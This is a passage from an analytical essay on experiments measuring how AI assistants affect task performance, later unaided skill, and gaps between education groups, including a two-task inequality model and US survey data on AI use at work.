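The whole gain comes from the open question. Multiple-choice scores were slightly lower among people who had been given the assistant, by 0.078 SD in the lower-education group and 0.075 SD in the higher-education group, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. This pattern makes sense because a participant could learn from the assistant's reply that the grill cooks were new without ever looking at the graph of orders.

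Even the gain on the open question was small compared with the assistant's effect on the emails. With access, about 35 more in every 100 lower-education participants identified the root cause in their email. If all of those extra participants could have given Ramiro a full answer afterward, the average score would have risen by about 0.69 points on the two-point scale. The actual gain of 0.237 SD equals at most 0.24 points, because scores between 0 and 2 can't have a standard deviation above 1.

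The net gain is therefore consistent with only about a third of those people still being able to explain the cause a few minutes later. This assumes they would have scored nothing on this question without AI; if many would have earned partial credit anyway, the share who could still explain it is higher. Either way, many people seem to have sent their boss a correct diagnosis that they could not repeat afterward.

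### Help and time

To find out who retained something, Cruces and colleagues split the 562 people in the treatment group at the median, both by how much of the task they had sought help with and by how much time they had spent on it. People who never used the assistant counted as having sought no help. Each of the four resulting groups contains roughly a quarter of the participants.

| | Task score (SD) | Follow-up score (SD) |
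|---|---|---|
| Much help, more time | 1.878 | 0.732 |
| Much help, less time | 1.972 | 0.065 |
| Little help, more time | 0.926 | 0.490 |
| Little help, less time | 0.554 | −0.154 |
| Control group | 0.301 | 0.165 |

The control group's figures are averages of its two education groups, weighted by their size.

Among participants who got a lot of help from the assistant, the quick ones scored 1.972 SD on the email and the slower ones 1.878 SD, a difference well within chance. In the follow-up, without the assistant, the slower participants scored 0.732 SD and the quick ones 0.065 SD.

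The quick users with much help come closest to what people usually mean by delegation. Their emails were about 1.7 SD better than the control group's, but minutes later they knew no more about the problem than people who had worked on it alone. Their follow-up score of 0.065 was a little below the control group's 0.165, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so we can't conclude that they did worse. Their low score also makes it unlikely that many participants cheated on the follow-up by pasting in text they had copied from the assistant earlier.

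People who spent more time and got little help wrote emails that were one SD worse than those of quick users who got much help, but they explained the problem 0.425 SD better afterward. An employer who judged the two groups by their emails would have sent the group that explained the problem less well into the meeting with Ramiro.

In their abstract, Cruces and colleagues conclude that people did much better in the follow-up "only when" they combined heavy use of the assistant with sustained effort of their own. The numbers don't quite support the "only". More time went with a follow-up score 0.667 SD higher among people who got much help and 0.644 SD higher among people who got little. More help went with a score 0.242 SD higher among slower participants and 0.219 SD higher among quick ones. Time and help each seem to add their own amount, with no sign that the combination is worth more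 than its parts. (The groups are small enough that a moderate bonus for combining them could still exist.)

The researchers did not randomly assign participants to work quickly or slowly. A conscientious participant who reads the staff table twice and checks the assistant's reply against it will take longer and probably remember more, but might have remembered just as much without AI. Time is also a crude measure of effort, since someone who took a phone call halfway through counts as slow. The pattern held after Cruces and colleagues adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these measures how careful or interested a person is. We therefore can't infer that making the quick users slow down would have raised their follow-up scores by 0.667 SD.

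The researchers also timed the control group, so they could check whether its slower members also did better in the follow-up. If those slower members did better by a similar margin, the advantage of taking more time would have little to do with AI.

In the same analysis within each education group, schooling seems to have mattered more when people engaged with the problem than when they let the assistant handle it. Among people who got a lot of help and spent more time, the higher-education group scored 0.896 SD in the follow-up and the lower-education group scored 0.508. Among people who got a lot of help and spent less time, the scores were 0.097 and 0.019. However, the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, and the analysis was exploratory.

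### Remembering a problem and solving a new one

The follow-up can show whether people could explain and recall a problem they had worked on minutes earlier, but not whether they had become better at solving such problems. Someone can remember that the new grill cooks caused the delays without being any quicker to spot the Friday pattern in the cafeteria or the odd advertising calendar at the appliance store. Cruces and colleagues are careful to say that gains "carry over" and do not call them learning.

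Cruces and co-authors had the materials for a more demanding test, because each participant saw only one of the three versions of the task. Giving participants a second version without AI, ideally some days later, would have shown whether those who had used the assistant were better or worse at finding a cause on their own. But it would also have doubled the length of the session, and a third of participants were already dropping out.

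The follow-up was also easier for AI users than a new problem would have been. The assistant had probably already answered the follow-up's main question, so they only needed to have read the reply. About half of the lower-education control group had failed to find the cause, and nobody told them what it was before Ramiro asked.

### Experiments with new questions

Other researchers have given people AI and then tested them without it on new questions. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people's unassisted ability afterward is flat or reduced. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, averaged the effects of AI on learning in 14 earlier studies and found a gain of 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). The individual results vary a lot, and several well-known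 ones are negative.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced math. The students solved more practice problems, but Contractor and Reyes report that they then scored 0.19 SD lower on an exam taken without it. Another version of the tool gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions. Students who practiced with that version scored 0.18 SD higher than those with ordinary GPT-4, which would cancel nearly all of the loss.

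*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found losses after much shorter exposure. The researchers ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the two on fractions, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three new problems.

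In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the new problems and the control group 74%. Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison is flawed because they had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test with the AI's help. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided pretest, and the difference shrank to 0.20 SD, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and the control group 89%.

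The AI group also skipped more of the new problems in each experiment (20% versus 11% in the first), although the difference in the second experiment could have been due to chance. Because pay did not depend on the answers, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had become less willing to persist.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. These people solved 65% of the new problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This resembles the split between quick and slow users in Argentina and has the same weakness. The 37 people who reported not using the AI solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had received help from it. Those who turned down the AI were most likely better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though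 the short pretest had not clearly shown a difference.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found the largest loss, though it was the smallest of these experiments. Software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterward and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. Each group had only 26 people, according to the software newsletter Engineer's Codex, so the true loss could plausibly be anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

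### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. The researchers let some of them use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterward, these students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others. On an unannounced test a week later, they scored 0.21 SD higher. The later result is only suggestive (p = 0.068), but the essays these students wrote without AI in the second session were also 0.24 SD better (p = 0.083).

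Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI for the essay were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed, though nobody broke them a week later. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

The students mostly used AI to explain things. A research assistant read their conversations and classed 61% of users as working with the AI and only 9% as having it do the work for them, with most of the rest doing both. Graders rated the first essays of the 9% who delegated 1.50 SD above the control group's. A week later, their unaided essays were 0.14 SD below the control group's. Delegation would be expected to produce this pattern, but 9% of the users is only about seven people. The label is also hard to apply consistently. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes had a language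 model sort the conversations, and it classed 32% of users as having the AI do the work for them.

Autor and colleagues (2026) studied patent lawyers with different levels of expertise. The trial's public registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a specialized assistant for drafting and critiquing patent claims and training in how to use it. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers who had used the assistant later did better work even without it, but junior lawyers did not.

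| Experiment | Use of AI | Later test without AI | Effect of earlier access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | One business email | Questions about the same problem, minutes later | +0.17 SD (less schooling), +0.07 SD (more schooling) |
| Bastani and colleagues | Math practice in school | Exam | −0.19 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 11 fraction problems | 3 new problems, at once | −0.20 SD |
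| Shen and Tamkin | Learning a programming library | Quiz on the library | −0.74 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes of study and writing | New questions on the same subject, at once and a week later | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
| Autor and colleagues | Patent drafting | Work without the assistant | Gain for senior lawyers, none for junior lawyers |

Each team used its own group's spread of scores as the unit, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

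### Why some people lose and others gain

How people perform after the assistant is removed depends largely on what they would have done if they had never had it. In the fraction experiments, the control group worked through the practice problems themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. This was decent practice, and people who simply asked the AI for the answer missed it. In Argentina, the control group worked on one problem and got no feedback, so AI users missed much less practice. A similar experiment with ten emails and a correct diagnosis after each might well have found that AI users did worse than the control group once the assistant was removed.

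The effect of removing the assistant also depends on what the later test covers. People are more likely to retain a benefit when the assistant's reply contained what they need for that test. An explanation of gene editing helps with most questions about gene editing, but the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next. This fits the results in Argentina, where scores rose on the question that the assistant's reply had probably answered but not on the details. It fits the programming experiment less well, because an assistant can explain a library as readily as it can explain carbon capture. The difference there may be that the developers had a job to finish, and *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* notes that those who delegated all of their coding were somewhat more productive.

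At Middlebury, by contrast, students could gain little by finishing early. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the work, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that this pattern may not hold in ordinary coursework, where students can use AI to finish sooner. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the harm to exam scores from using AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored the same.

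In all of these comparisons, people chose whether to hurry or to ask for hints. Experiments that randomly steer people toward one way of using the same tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. Some changed the tool, for example by having it withhold answers, and others gave people written guidance or required them to take notes. In four of the six, participants steered toward doing more of the thinking later scored higher, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. The other two found no clear difference. In one of those, written guidance reduced how often students pasted in questions but did not raise their exam scores. So the way people used the assistant probably caused at least part of the gap between engaged and hurried users in Argentina, although nobody can say how much.

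Motivation is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than it did before. Their participants had nothing to lose by giving up. The participants in Argentina could earn up to 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage and knew that questions were coming, both of which would tend to keep them trying. If lost motivation explains much of the harm in the fraction experiments, paying for correct answers should reduce it, and testing this would be cheap.

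Prior knowledge may also affect how much people learn from AI. A senior patent lawyer can probably see why the assistant's version of a claim is better and use the idea again, while a junior lawyer may see only that it reads well. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a gain among less experienced people. Law students who used AI early in an exercise did better later without it, but they already had some legal training. If prior knowledge helps people learn from AI, the higher-education group in Argentina should have kept more of its gain than the lower-education group. The estimates point slightly the other way, but they are too imprecise to be strong evidence against the idea.

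## Why AI narrows gaps in some studies and widens them in others

*No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) found that ChatGPT helped people with and without degrees about equally when both groups did the same written tasks. The experiment took place in July 2023, two years before the one in Argentina, with 1,041 people in the UK recruited through the survey company YouGov. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use any AI tools.

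### Three short tasks in the UK

In the easiest task, participants improved a restaurant owner's email to a struggling manager. The draft was full of mistakes and included a threat to fire the manager. Next, they read one article for and one against a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions) and explained which was more convincing. The hardest task had three questions about a dense passage on fossil pollen and Irish farming, which the researchers took from a practice test for American law schools. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

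ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.84 points on the email, 0.43 on the articles and 1.35 on the passage. Graduates scored higher than non-graduates both with and without it.

| | Graduates' lead without ChatGPT | Graduates' lead with ChatGPT | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.15 | 0.33 | +0.17 (−0.19 to 0.53) |
| Articles | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.09 (−0.37 to 0.19) |
| Passage | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.12 (−0.48 to 0.24) |

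These figures use the survey weights, which make the sample more like the working-age population. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

Cruces and colleagues reply that the UK tasks showed no education gap without AI. They cite a 2025 version of the study, whereas the figures above are from the October 2023 draft. In that draft, their claim holds fairly well for the email and the articles but not for the passage. Graduates without ChatGPT led by 0.41 points on the passage (about 0.4 SD), not far below the 0.548 SD gap in Argentina. ChatGPT narrowed that lead by about 28%.

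The UK study was too small to settle the question. Only 213 participants had no degree, so the estimates for them are imprecise. If AI had closed three-quarters of the gap on the passage, the gap would have fallen by 0.31 points, well inside the confidence interval. The same is true of the other two tasks. The UK results are compatible with no equalizing effect and with one proportionally as large as that in Argentina.

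The non-graduates were also an unusual group. YouGov had asked 34,211 people whether they had their own ChatGPT account, and the researchers recruited only from the 16% who did. About 79% of the participants had a degree. Someone without a degree who had already signed up for ChatGPT by the spring of 2023 was probably more comfortable with computers and text than most non-graduates. That would make the education gap smaller in the study than in the population.

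The UK participants also had less help. They used their own accounts, and about 70% were on a mobile device. Nobody loaded the texts into the chatbot for them or gave them a practice exercise. If that help benefited people with less schooling more, part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the setup rather than the countries or the tasks.

Cruces and colleagues describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, to compare AI-assisted performance between education groups on the same task. The UK team had made that comparison earlier, but with far fewer people in one of the groups.

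### A narrower spread, by one measure

Haslberger and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT reduced inequality within occupations in most cases. They measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. This measure fell in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and occupational group and rose in the other six. Two of the falls and three of the rises were statistically significant at the 5% level.

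The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it can fall even when scores move further apart, if the average rises enough. ChatGPT raised the average, but in the sample as a whole the standard deviation also rose on all three tasks, for example from 1.0 to 1.6 points on the passage. By this measure, AI would also have reduced inequality within each education group in Argentina, where averages rose a lot and standard deviations hardly moved. Studies that report "less inequality" may define it differently, so a comparison between them should start with their definitions.

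The only gap that clearly widened was between age groups. On the passage, people over 50 gained 0.5 points less than people aged 35 or under. But only half of the older people in the treatment group used ChatGPT for it, compared with 81% of the younger ones. Dividing each group's gain by the increase in its use of AI gives about 2.0 points for both, so older people who used ChatGPT seem to have gained as much as younger ones.

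### Studies where weaker workers gained most

The idea of AI as an equalizer comes largely from four studies of people already in skilled or specialized work.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang had 453 college-educated professionals do two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. ChatGPT saved them 11 minutes on a task that took the control group 27, and it raised quality by 0.45 SD. People who had done badly on the first task wrote better and faster with ChatGPT, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved time.

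In the control group, grades on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14, so a person's first grade predicted their second much less well.

Noy and Zhang also had professionals grade ChatGPT's unedited output, a benchmark that the experiment in Argentina lacks. People who used ChatGPT scored no higher than ChatGPT did alone. A third of the treatment group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less.

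Copying alone would explain most of the equalizing here, as it could in Argentina. About 80% of the treatment group and perhaps 15% of the control group used ChatGPT. If all these users had handed in equally good text, and the overall spread of grades had stayed the same, the correlation would have fallen from 0.41 to about 0.10, which is close to the actual figure of 0.14.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Cruces and colleagues report that the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and that novices and less skilled agents resolved 30–34% more. The economist Guy Lichtinger writes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the most experienced agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little. The company did not assign the assistant at random, so the study is weaker evidence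 of cause and effect than a randomized experiment.

Dell'Acqua and co-authors studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks that suited the AI, the quality of work rose by about 43% among consultants who had performed worse beforehand and 17% among those who had performed better. Cui and co-authors ran three workplace experiments with 4,867 software developers. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, and the less experienced ones gained more.

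These results have now passed peer review. *Science* published Noy and Zhang's paper in 2023, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the customer-support study in 2025, and *Organization Science* published the consultant study in 2026. *Management Science* has accepted the study of developers. The main figures changed little from earlier versions of the papers. For example, the average gain in the customer-support study went from 14% to 15%.

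### Studies where stronger workers gained most

Otis and co-authors gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant that offered business advice. Cruces and colleagues report that the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profit on average, but that owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while owners whose businesses had been doing badly lost. In the debating study by Roldán-Monés, the stronger debaters also gained more from AI.

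In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Daniotti and co-authors used data on more than 160,000 software developers. Experienced developers became more productive with AI, but those early in their careers showed little sign of benefiting. Cui and co-authors found the opposite in the same line of work.

The self-study experiment by Anand and Idan is harder to classify. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. ChatGPT created a gap between students who were more and less skilled at using it, but it did not widen the gaps by grades or prior knowledge. Giving beginners an outline of the essential topics reduced the spread in their results, which suggests that some of the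 gap came from not knowing what to ask about.

### What separates the two kinds of result

The table sorts the studies by task, the kind of skill they compared, and whether AI could supply the finished product. The entries in the third column are judgments, since few studies measured this directly.

| Study | Task | Could AI supply the whole answer? | Measure of skill | Who gained more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
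| Noy and Zhang | Professional writing | Yes | Earlier performance | Weaker writers |
| Dell'Acqua and co-authors | Consulting tasks that suited AI | Mostly | Earlier performance | Weaker consultants |
| Brynjolfsson and co-authors | Customer support | Often | Experience and earlier performance | Novices and weaker agents |
| Cruces and colleagues | Business email | Yes, given the full question | Schooling | People with less schooling |
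| Haslberger and colleagues | Three short text tasks | Yes | Schooling | No clear difference |
| Cui and co-authors | Programming | Partly | Experience | Less experienced developers |
| Daniotti and co-authors | Programming | Partly | Experience | More experienced developers |
| Roldán-Monés | Debating | No | Ability | Stronger debaters |
| Otis and co-authors | Running a business | No | Earlier performance | Stronger owners |
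| Anand and Idan | Learning a subject | No | Grades and prior knowledge | No difference by either |

The third column separates the results best. Weaker performers usually gained more than stronger ones when people could hand in what the AI produced, but usually not when they had to turn its help into something else, such as a reply to an opponent or a decision about their shop. A business owner has to decide whether a chatbot's advice suits the shop and its customers and then carry it out, and people who already run a business well are probably better at both.

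Noy and Zhang found signs of the same limit in ordinary jobs. Two weeks after their experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful, mostly because it lacked information about their particular customers or products. The tasks in their experiment required no such information, and neither did the boss's email in the Argentine experiment.

A researcher who commented on Lichtinger's post makes a similar distinction between well-defined and messy problems. On well-defined problems, AI is more likely to be right, and its answers are easier to check. In the commenter's own experiment, AI narrowed the gap partly by making the high performers worse, possibly by overloading them with extra information.

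Programming is in the middle of the table, with one result showing a narrower gap and one showing a wider gap. The study by Cui and co-authors is the better guide to what happens when a company gives its developers an AI assistant, because access was assigned at random. Daniotti and co-authors observed developers who had chosen whether and how to use AI, so the experienced ones may have picked better uses for it or taken on more work for other reasons.

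Differences in how studies measure skill don't explain why some find that AI narrows gaps and others find that it widens them. Studies that measure skill by experience have found both results, and so have studies that use earlier performance. But the measure does affect how much a narrower gap matters. In Noy and Zhang's control group, the earlier grade accounted for about 17% of the variation in later grades (0.41 squared). In the Argentine experiment, education group accounted for only about 6% of the variation without AI. Schooling is a weaker predictor of task performance, so closing the gap between education groups leaves more of the inequality in place.

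The UK experiment gives little support to another popular explanation, that AI helps weak performers with simple tasks and strong performers with complex ones. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, quote *The Economist* making this argument. In the experiment, ChatGPT helped most with the difficult passage and least with the two articles, which were of medium difficulty but had no right answer. It did not clearly help graduates more on any of the three.

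### A model with two tasks

Benzell and Myers built a simple mathematical model of these experiments. Of the ten studies they list, seven found that AI reduced inequality and three found that AI increased it. They show how the same technology could have either effect.

In the model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker's output depends on skill at both:

Output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

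Because the skills are multiplied, being good at one task is worth more to someone who is also good at the other. An AI tool can do one of the tasks with skill *A*. Workers know how good it is, and they use it only if it is better than they are. If it does task 1, then:

Output = √(the larger of *A* and skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

Suppose a job consists of drafting reports and judging which remedy will work, and AI can only draft. Ana has a skill of 9 at drafting and 16 at judgment, so her output is √(9 × 16) = 12. Bruno has 4 and 9, so his is √(4 × 9) = 6. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

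| AI's drafting skill | Ana's output | Bruno's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 64 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

While the AI drafts better than Bruno but no better than Ana, only Bruno uses it, and the gap between them shrinks. Once it drafts better than both, they both use it, so their drafts are equally good and they differ only in judgment. Each further improvement in drafting helps Ana more because she has better judgment to combine with it, so the gap grows again.

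In an experiment run when the AI's skill was 9, AI would halve the gap, but that result wouldn't imply that a better AI would close the rest.

In the revised version, which NBER issued under the same title, Benzell and Myers (2026) report that inequality falls and then rises in many of the cases they study. The rise depends partly on how one measures inequality. Ana produces twice as much as Bruno at the start, and a third more than him once the AI's drafting skill reaches 9, the same as hers. That ratio stays the same as the AI improves further. The gap in units of output grows only because both of them produce more, and it doesn't return to its original size until the AI's drafting skill reaches 36, four times Ana's.

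The ratio can also rise if good drafting can't make up for poor judgment. Suppose a report is only as good as the worse of its two parts. Ana then starts at 9 and Bruno at 4. An AI with a drafting skill of 9 raises Bruno to 9, level with Ana, because his judgment is also 9. An AI with a drafting skill of 16 raises Ana to 16 but leaves Bruno at 9, limited by his judgment. Benzell and Myers' general formula covers both this case and the milder one in the table.

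### When people are good at different things

Ana is better than Bruno at both tasks. The model gives different results when workers have opposite strengths.

Suppose Carla has a skill of 16 at drafting and 4 at judgment, for an output of 8. Diego has 4 at drafting and 9 at judgment, for an output of 6. An AI with a skill of 9 at drafting raises Diego's output to 9 but doesn't help Carla, who already drafts better than it does, so Diego ends up slightly ahead. An AI with a skill of 9 at judgment instead raises Carla's output to 12 and leaves Diego's at 6, which widens the gap between them from 2 to 6.

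Whether AI narrows a gap therefore depends on which task it does and on whether the people who are bad at that task are also bad at the rest of the job. The general level of skill in the workforce isn't enough to predict the result. A study that measured only the size of the gap would also miss a change like Diego's, because it would record a fall from 2 to 1 without showing that the two workers had swapped places.

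People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. Among 1,618 Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, a college admission test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined, ranging from about 0.3 to 0.8. They think this helps explain why most experiments so far have found that AI reduces inequality. The AI was better than the weakest workers but not better than the best, and the weakest were usually weak at several things.

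Hiring can change this. Suppose a company hires only people whose output is 12. It might employ someone with skills of 9 and 16, someone with 12 and 12, and someone with 16 and 9. Within the company, the people who are better at one task are worse at the other, even if the two skills go together in the town outside. Benzell and Myers derive a formula for the correlation inside a firm that hires this way:

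Correlation within the firm = −exp(−σ² × (1 − *r*) / 2)

Here *r* is the correlation in the population and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of each skill. If *r* is 0.61 and σ is 1, the correlation inside the firm would be about −0.82.

Real companies don't sort people this perfectly. A new customer-support agent is probably worse than an experienced colleague at most parts of the job, which would explain why AI narrowed the gap between them inside a single firm. But the formula shows that hiring, besides hiding much of a gap, can change whether AI narrows or widens it. This is another reason not to infer AI's effect on gaps in the population from its effect on gaps among colleagues.

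### Where the model falls short

In the model, AI never makes anyone worse off, because people use it only when it is better than they are. But in Kenya, the weaker business owners lost money. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that people did worse with AI in some experiments, and attribute this to mistaken beliefs about how good it is. If people with less knowledge are more likely to trust bad advice, AI could widen a gap that it narrows in the model.

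The model also doesn't explain the debaters' results well. In the model, AI can widen the gap when people who are good at one part of the work tend to be good at the rest, but only if the AI is far better than the best person at its part. That is a lot to assume about a chatbot's help with debate preparation in the early 2020s. It seems more likely that the stronger debaters made better use of the tool.

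Benzell and Myers leave out differences in the ability to use AI, and they note that their predictions would be less clear-cut if they counted it as a third task. It may have been the most important task in the Argentine experiment, because how fully people passed on the boss's questions to the AI was strongly associated with their scores and hardly at all with their schooling. Adding this skill to the model would reproduce the experiment's result, a much smaller gap between education groups and about as much inequality within them as before.

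### Would a better assistant close the rest of the gap?

The 0.139 SD gap that remained with AI comes from an experiment that used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which is several generations behind the models of late 2026.

So far, progress in AI has not reversed its equalizing effect on short, self-contained writing tasks. Noy and Zhang found the effect with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, and Cruces and colleagues found it with a much more capable model in late 2025. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different participants, tasks and measures of skill.

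A current model would probably narrow the gap on the boss's email further. Even with access to GPT-4.1, more than a tenth of each education group missed the root cause, and a stronger model should miss it less often. Given a report but no question, it would also be more likely to ask for the email or cover everything a boss might want to know. Participants would then lose less by asking for only part of what they needed. As nearly everyone's answer approached full marks, the differences between users would shrink toward zero.

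But a better assistant does nothing for people who don't open it. Suppose a new model raised every user's average to 2 SD, roughly what people who got a lot of help already scored, and non-users scored the same as the control group. With the rates of use in the experiment, the averages would be:

Lower-education group = 0.811 × 2 + 0.189 × 0 ≈ 1.62

Higher-education group = 0.858 × 2 + 0.142 × 0.548 ≈ 1.79

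With the improved assistant, the gap would be 0.17 SD, slightly larger than the actual 0.139, even though schooling made no difference among users. The higher-education group would gain a little more from the improvement because more of its members used the assistant. On this task, closing the rest of the gap may therefore depend more on getting people to use the assistant than on improving it.

AI could also widen the gap, because jobs change when tools improve. If anyone can produce a near-perfect reply to Ramiro in two minutes, he has no reason to pay for one or to judge his staff by it. He might instead ask someone to work out why profits are falling at all of his restaurants, decide what data to collect and persuade the cooks to accept a new rota. AI would do much of that work, but not all. In the model, this is the lower half of Ana and Bruno's table, where the AI drafts better than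 either of them and their remaining difference in judgment matters more.

Stronger models could also make mistakes harder to catch. Everyone learns to check a chatbot that is often wrong, but if it is subtly wrong only once in fifty times, the person who notices probably knows the subject well. The experiment in Argentina used tasks that a capable model could solve, so it did not test this.

A weakness of this argument is that the gap reopens only if AI improves unevenly across tasks. If AI with a skill of 16 did both tasks for Ana and Bruno, each of them would produce 16 and there would be no gap. Benzell and Myers find that balanced improvement across tasks is the quickest route to equality in their model, although they note that equality is complete only because the model has no tasks that AI can't do. AI has improved at analysis as well as at writing, so it isn't safe to assume that judgment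 will remain a human task after drafting is automated.

For the gap between education groups to reopen, people with more schooling would also have to be better at the work AI leaves to them. They were barely better at telling GPT-4.1 what they needed. Their higher scores once the assistant was gone suggest that they may have a larger advantage in spotting a wrong answer or choosing which problem to work on, but neither ability was part of the task.

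A repeat of the same experiment with a current model would probably find a smaller gap among the people who used it. A wider gap seems more likely in longer and less defined work, where the debating and Kenyan studies are closer precedents. This second prediction is much less certain, since those studies also used older models, and a newer one might give a struggling shop owner advice good enough to follow without changes.

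## From a task score to wages and jobs

Cruces and colleagues do not treat their estimates as predictions about wages, because the experiment did not include firms, salaries or the way employers divide up work. Writing a better email with AI can raise someone's pay only if that person has the tool at work. Employers then decide how much the assisted work is worth, whether they need to hire anyone to do it, and whom to hire.

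### Who uses AI at work

Everyone in the treatment group received the assistant and a tutorial. Outside the experiment, AI use is higher among people with more schooling and among managers and professionals, according to a 2026 analysis by Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that Cruces and colleagues cite.

Several American surveys agree. In November 2025, 58.7% of employed college graduates had used AI in their job during the previous year, compared with 22.9% of other workers, according to the New York Fed's *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026). (The New York Fed is a regional arm of the US central bank.)

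In March 2026, 46% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarize information, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). These tasks are close to what the boss's email called for. The share was 25% among workers with some college or a two-year degree and 16% among those with a high school diploma or less.

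The gap in AI use between education groups may be growing. The Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2025, the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 20% to 28% among those with a bachelor's degree and from 13% to 16% among those without one, according to eWeek's *1 in 5 US Workers Now Use AI on the Job*.

Employers account for some of this. In the New York Fed survey, 37% of workers said their workplace didn't offer AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited them. Only 15.9% worked for an employer that offered training, and workers without a degree were the least likely to work for one.

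### How unequal use could cancel the effect

If only a share of each education group has the assistant, the group's average rises by the same share of the effect of access (1.242 SD for the lower-education group and 0.834 SD for the higher-education group):

Education gap = 0.548 + 0.834 × (share of the higher-education group with AI) − 1.242 × (share of the lower-education group with AI)

The gap stays at 0.548 SD if the share of people with less schooling who have the assistant is 0.834 / 1.242, or about 67%, of the share of people with more schooling who have it. So if everyone with more schooling has the assistant, the gap narrows only if more than about 67% of people with less schooling have it too. If half of them do, the gap widens to 0.761 SD, even though the assistant helps them more on average. Given the standard errors of the two effects, the break-even figure is somewhere between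 about 51% and 83%.

The next table puts the American survey figures into the equation.

| Survey | Workers with a degree | Other workers | Ratio | Implied gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, any use at work, 2025 | 58.7% | 22.9% | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, summarizing and similar tasks, high school or less, 2026 | 46% | 16% | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, same tasks, some college, 2026 | 46% | 25% | 0.54 | 0.62 |
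| Pew figures in eWeek, 2025 | 28% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Pew figures in eWeek, 2024 | 20% | 13% | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Every ratio is below the break-even point of 0.67, so at these rates of use AI would widen the gap, by more than a third in the first row and hardly at all in the last. The two effects are for access to AI, whereas the surveys measure its use. Replacing them with the larger effects of use barely changes the break-even point but raises the gap in the first row to about 0.83.

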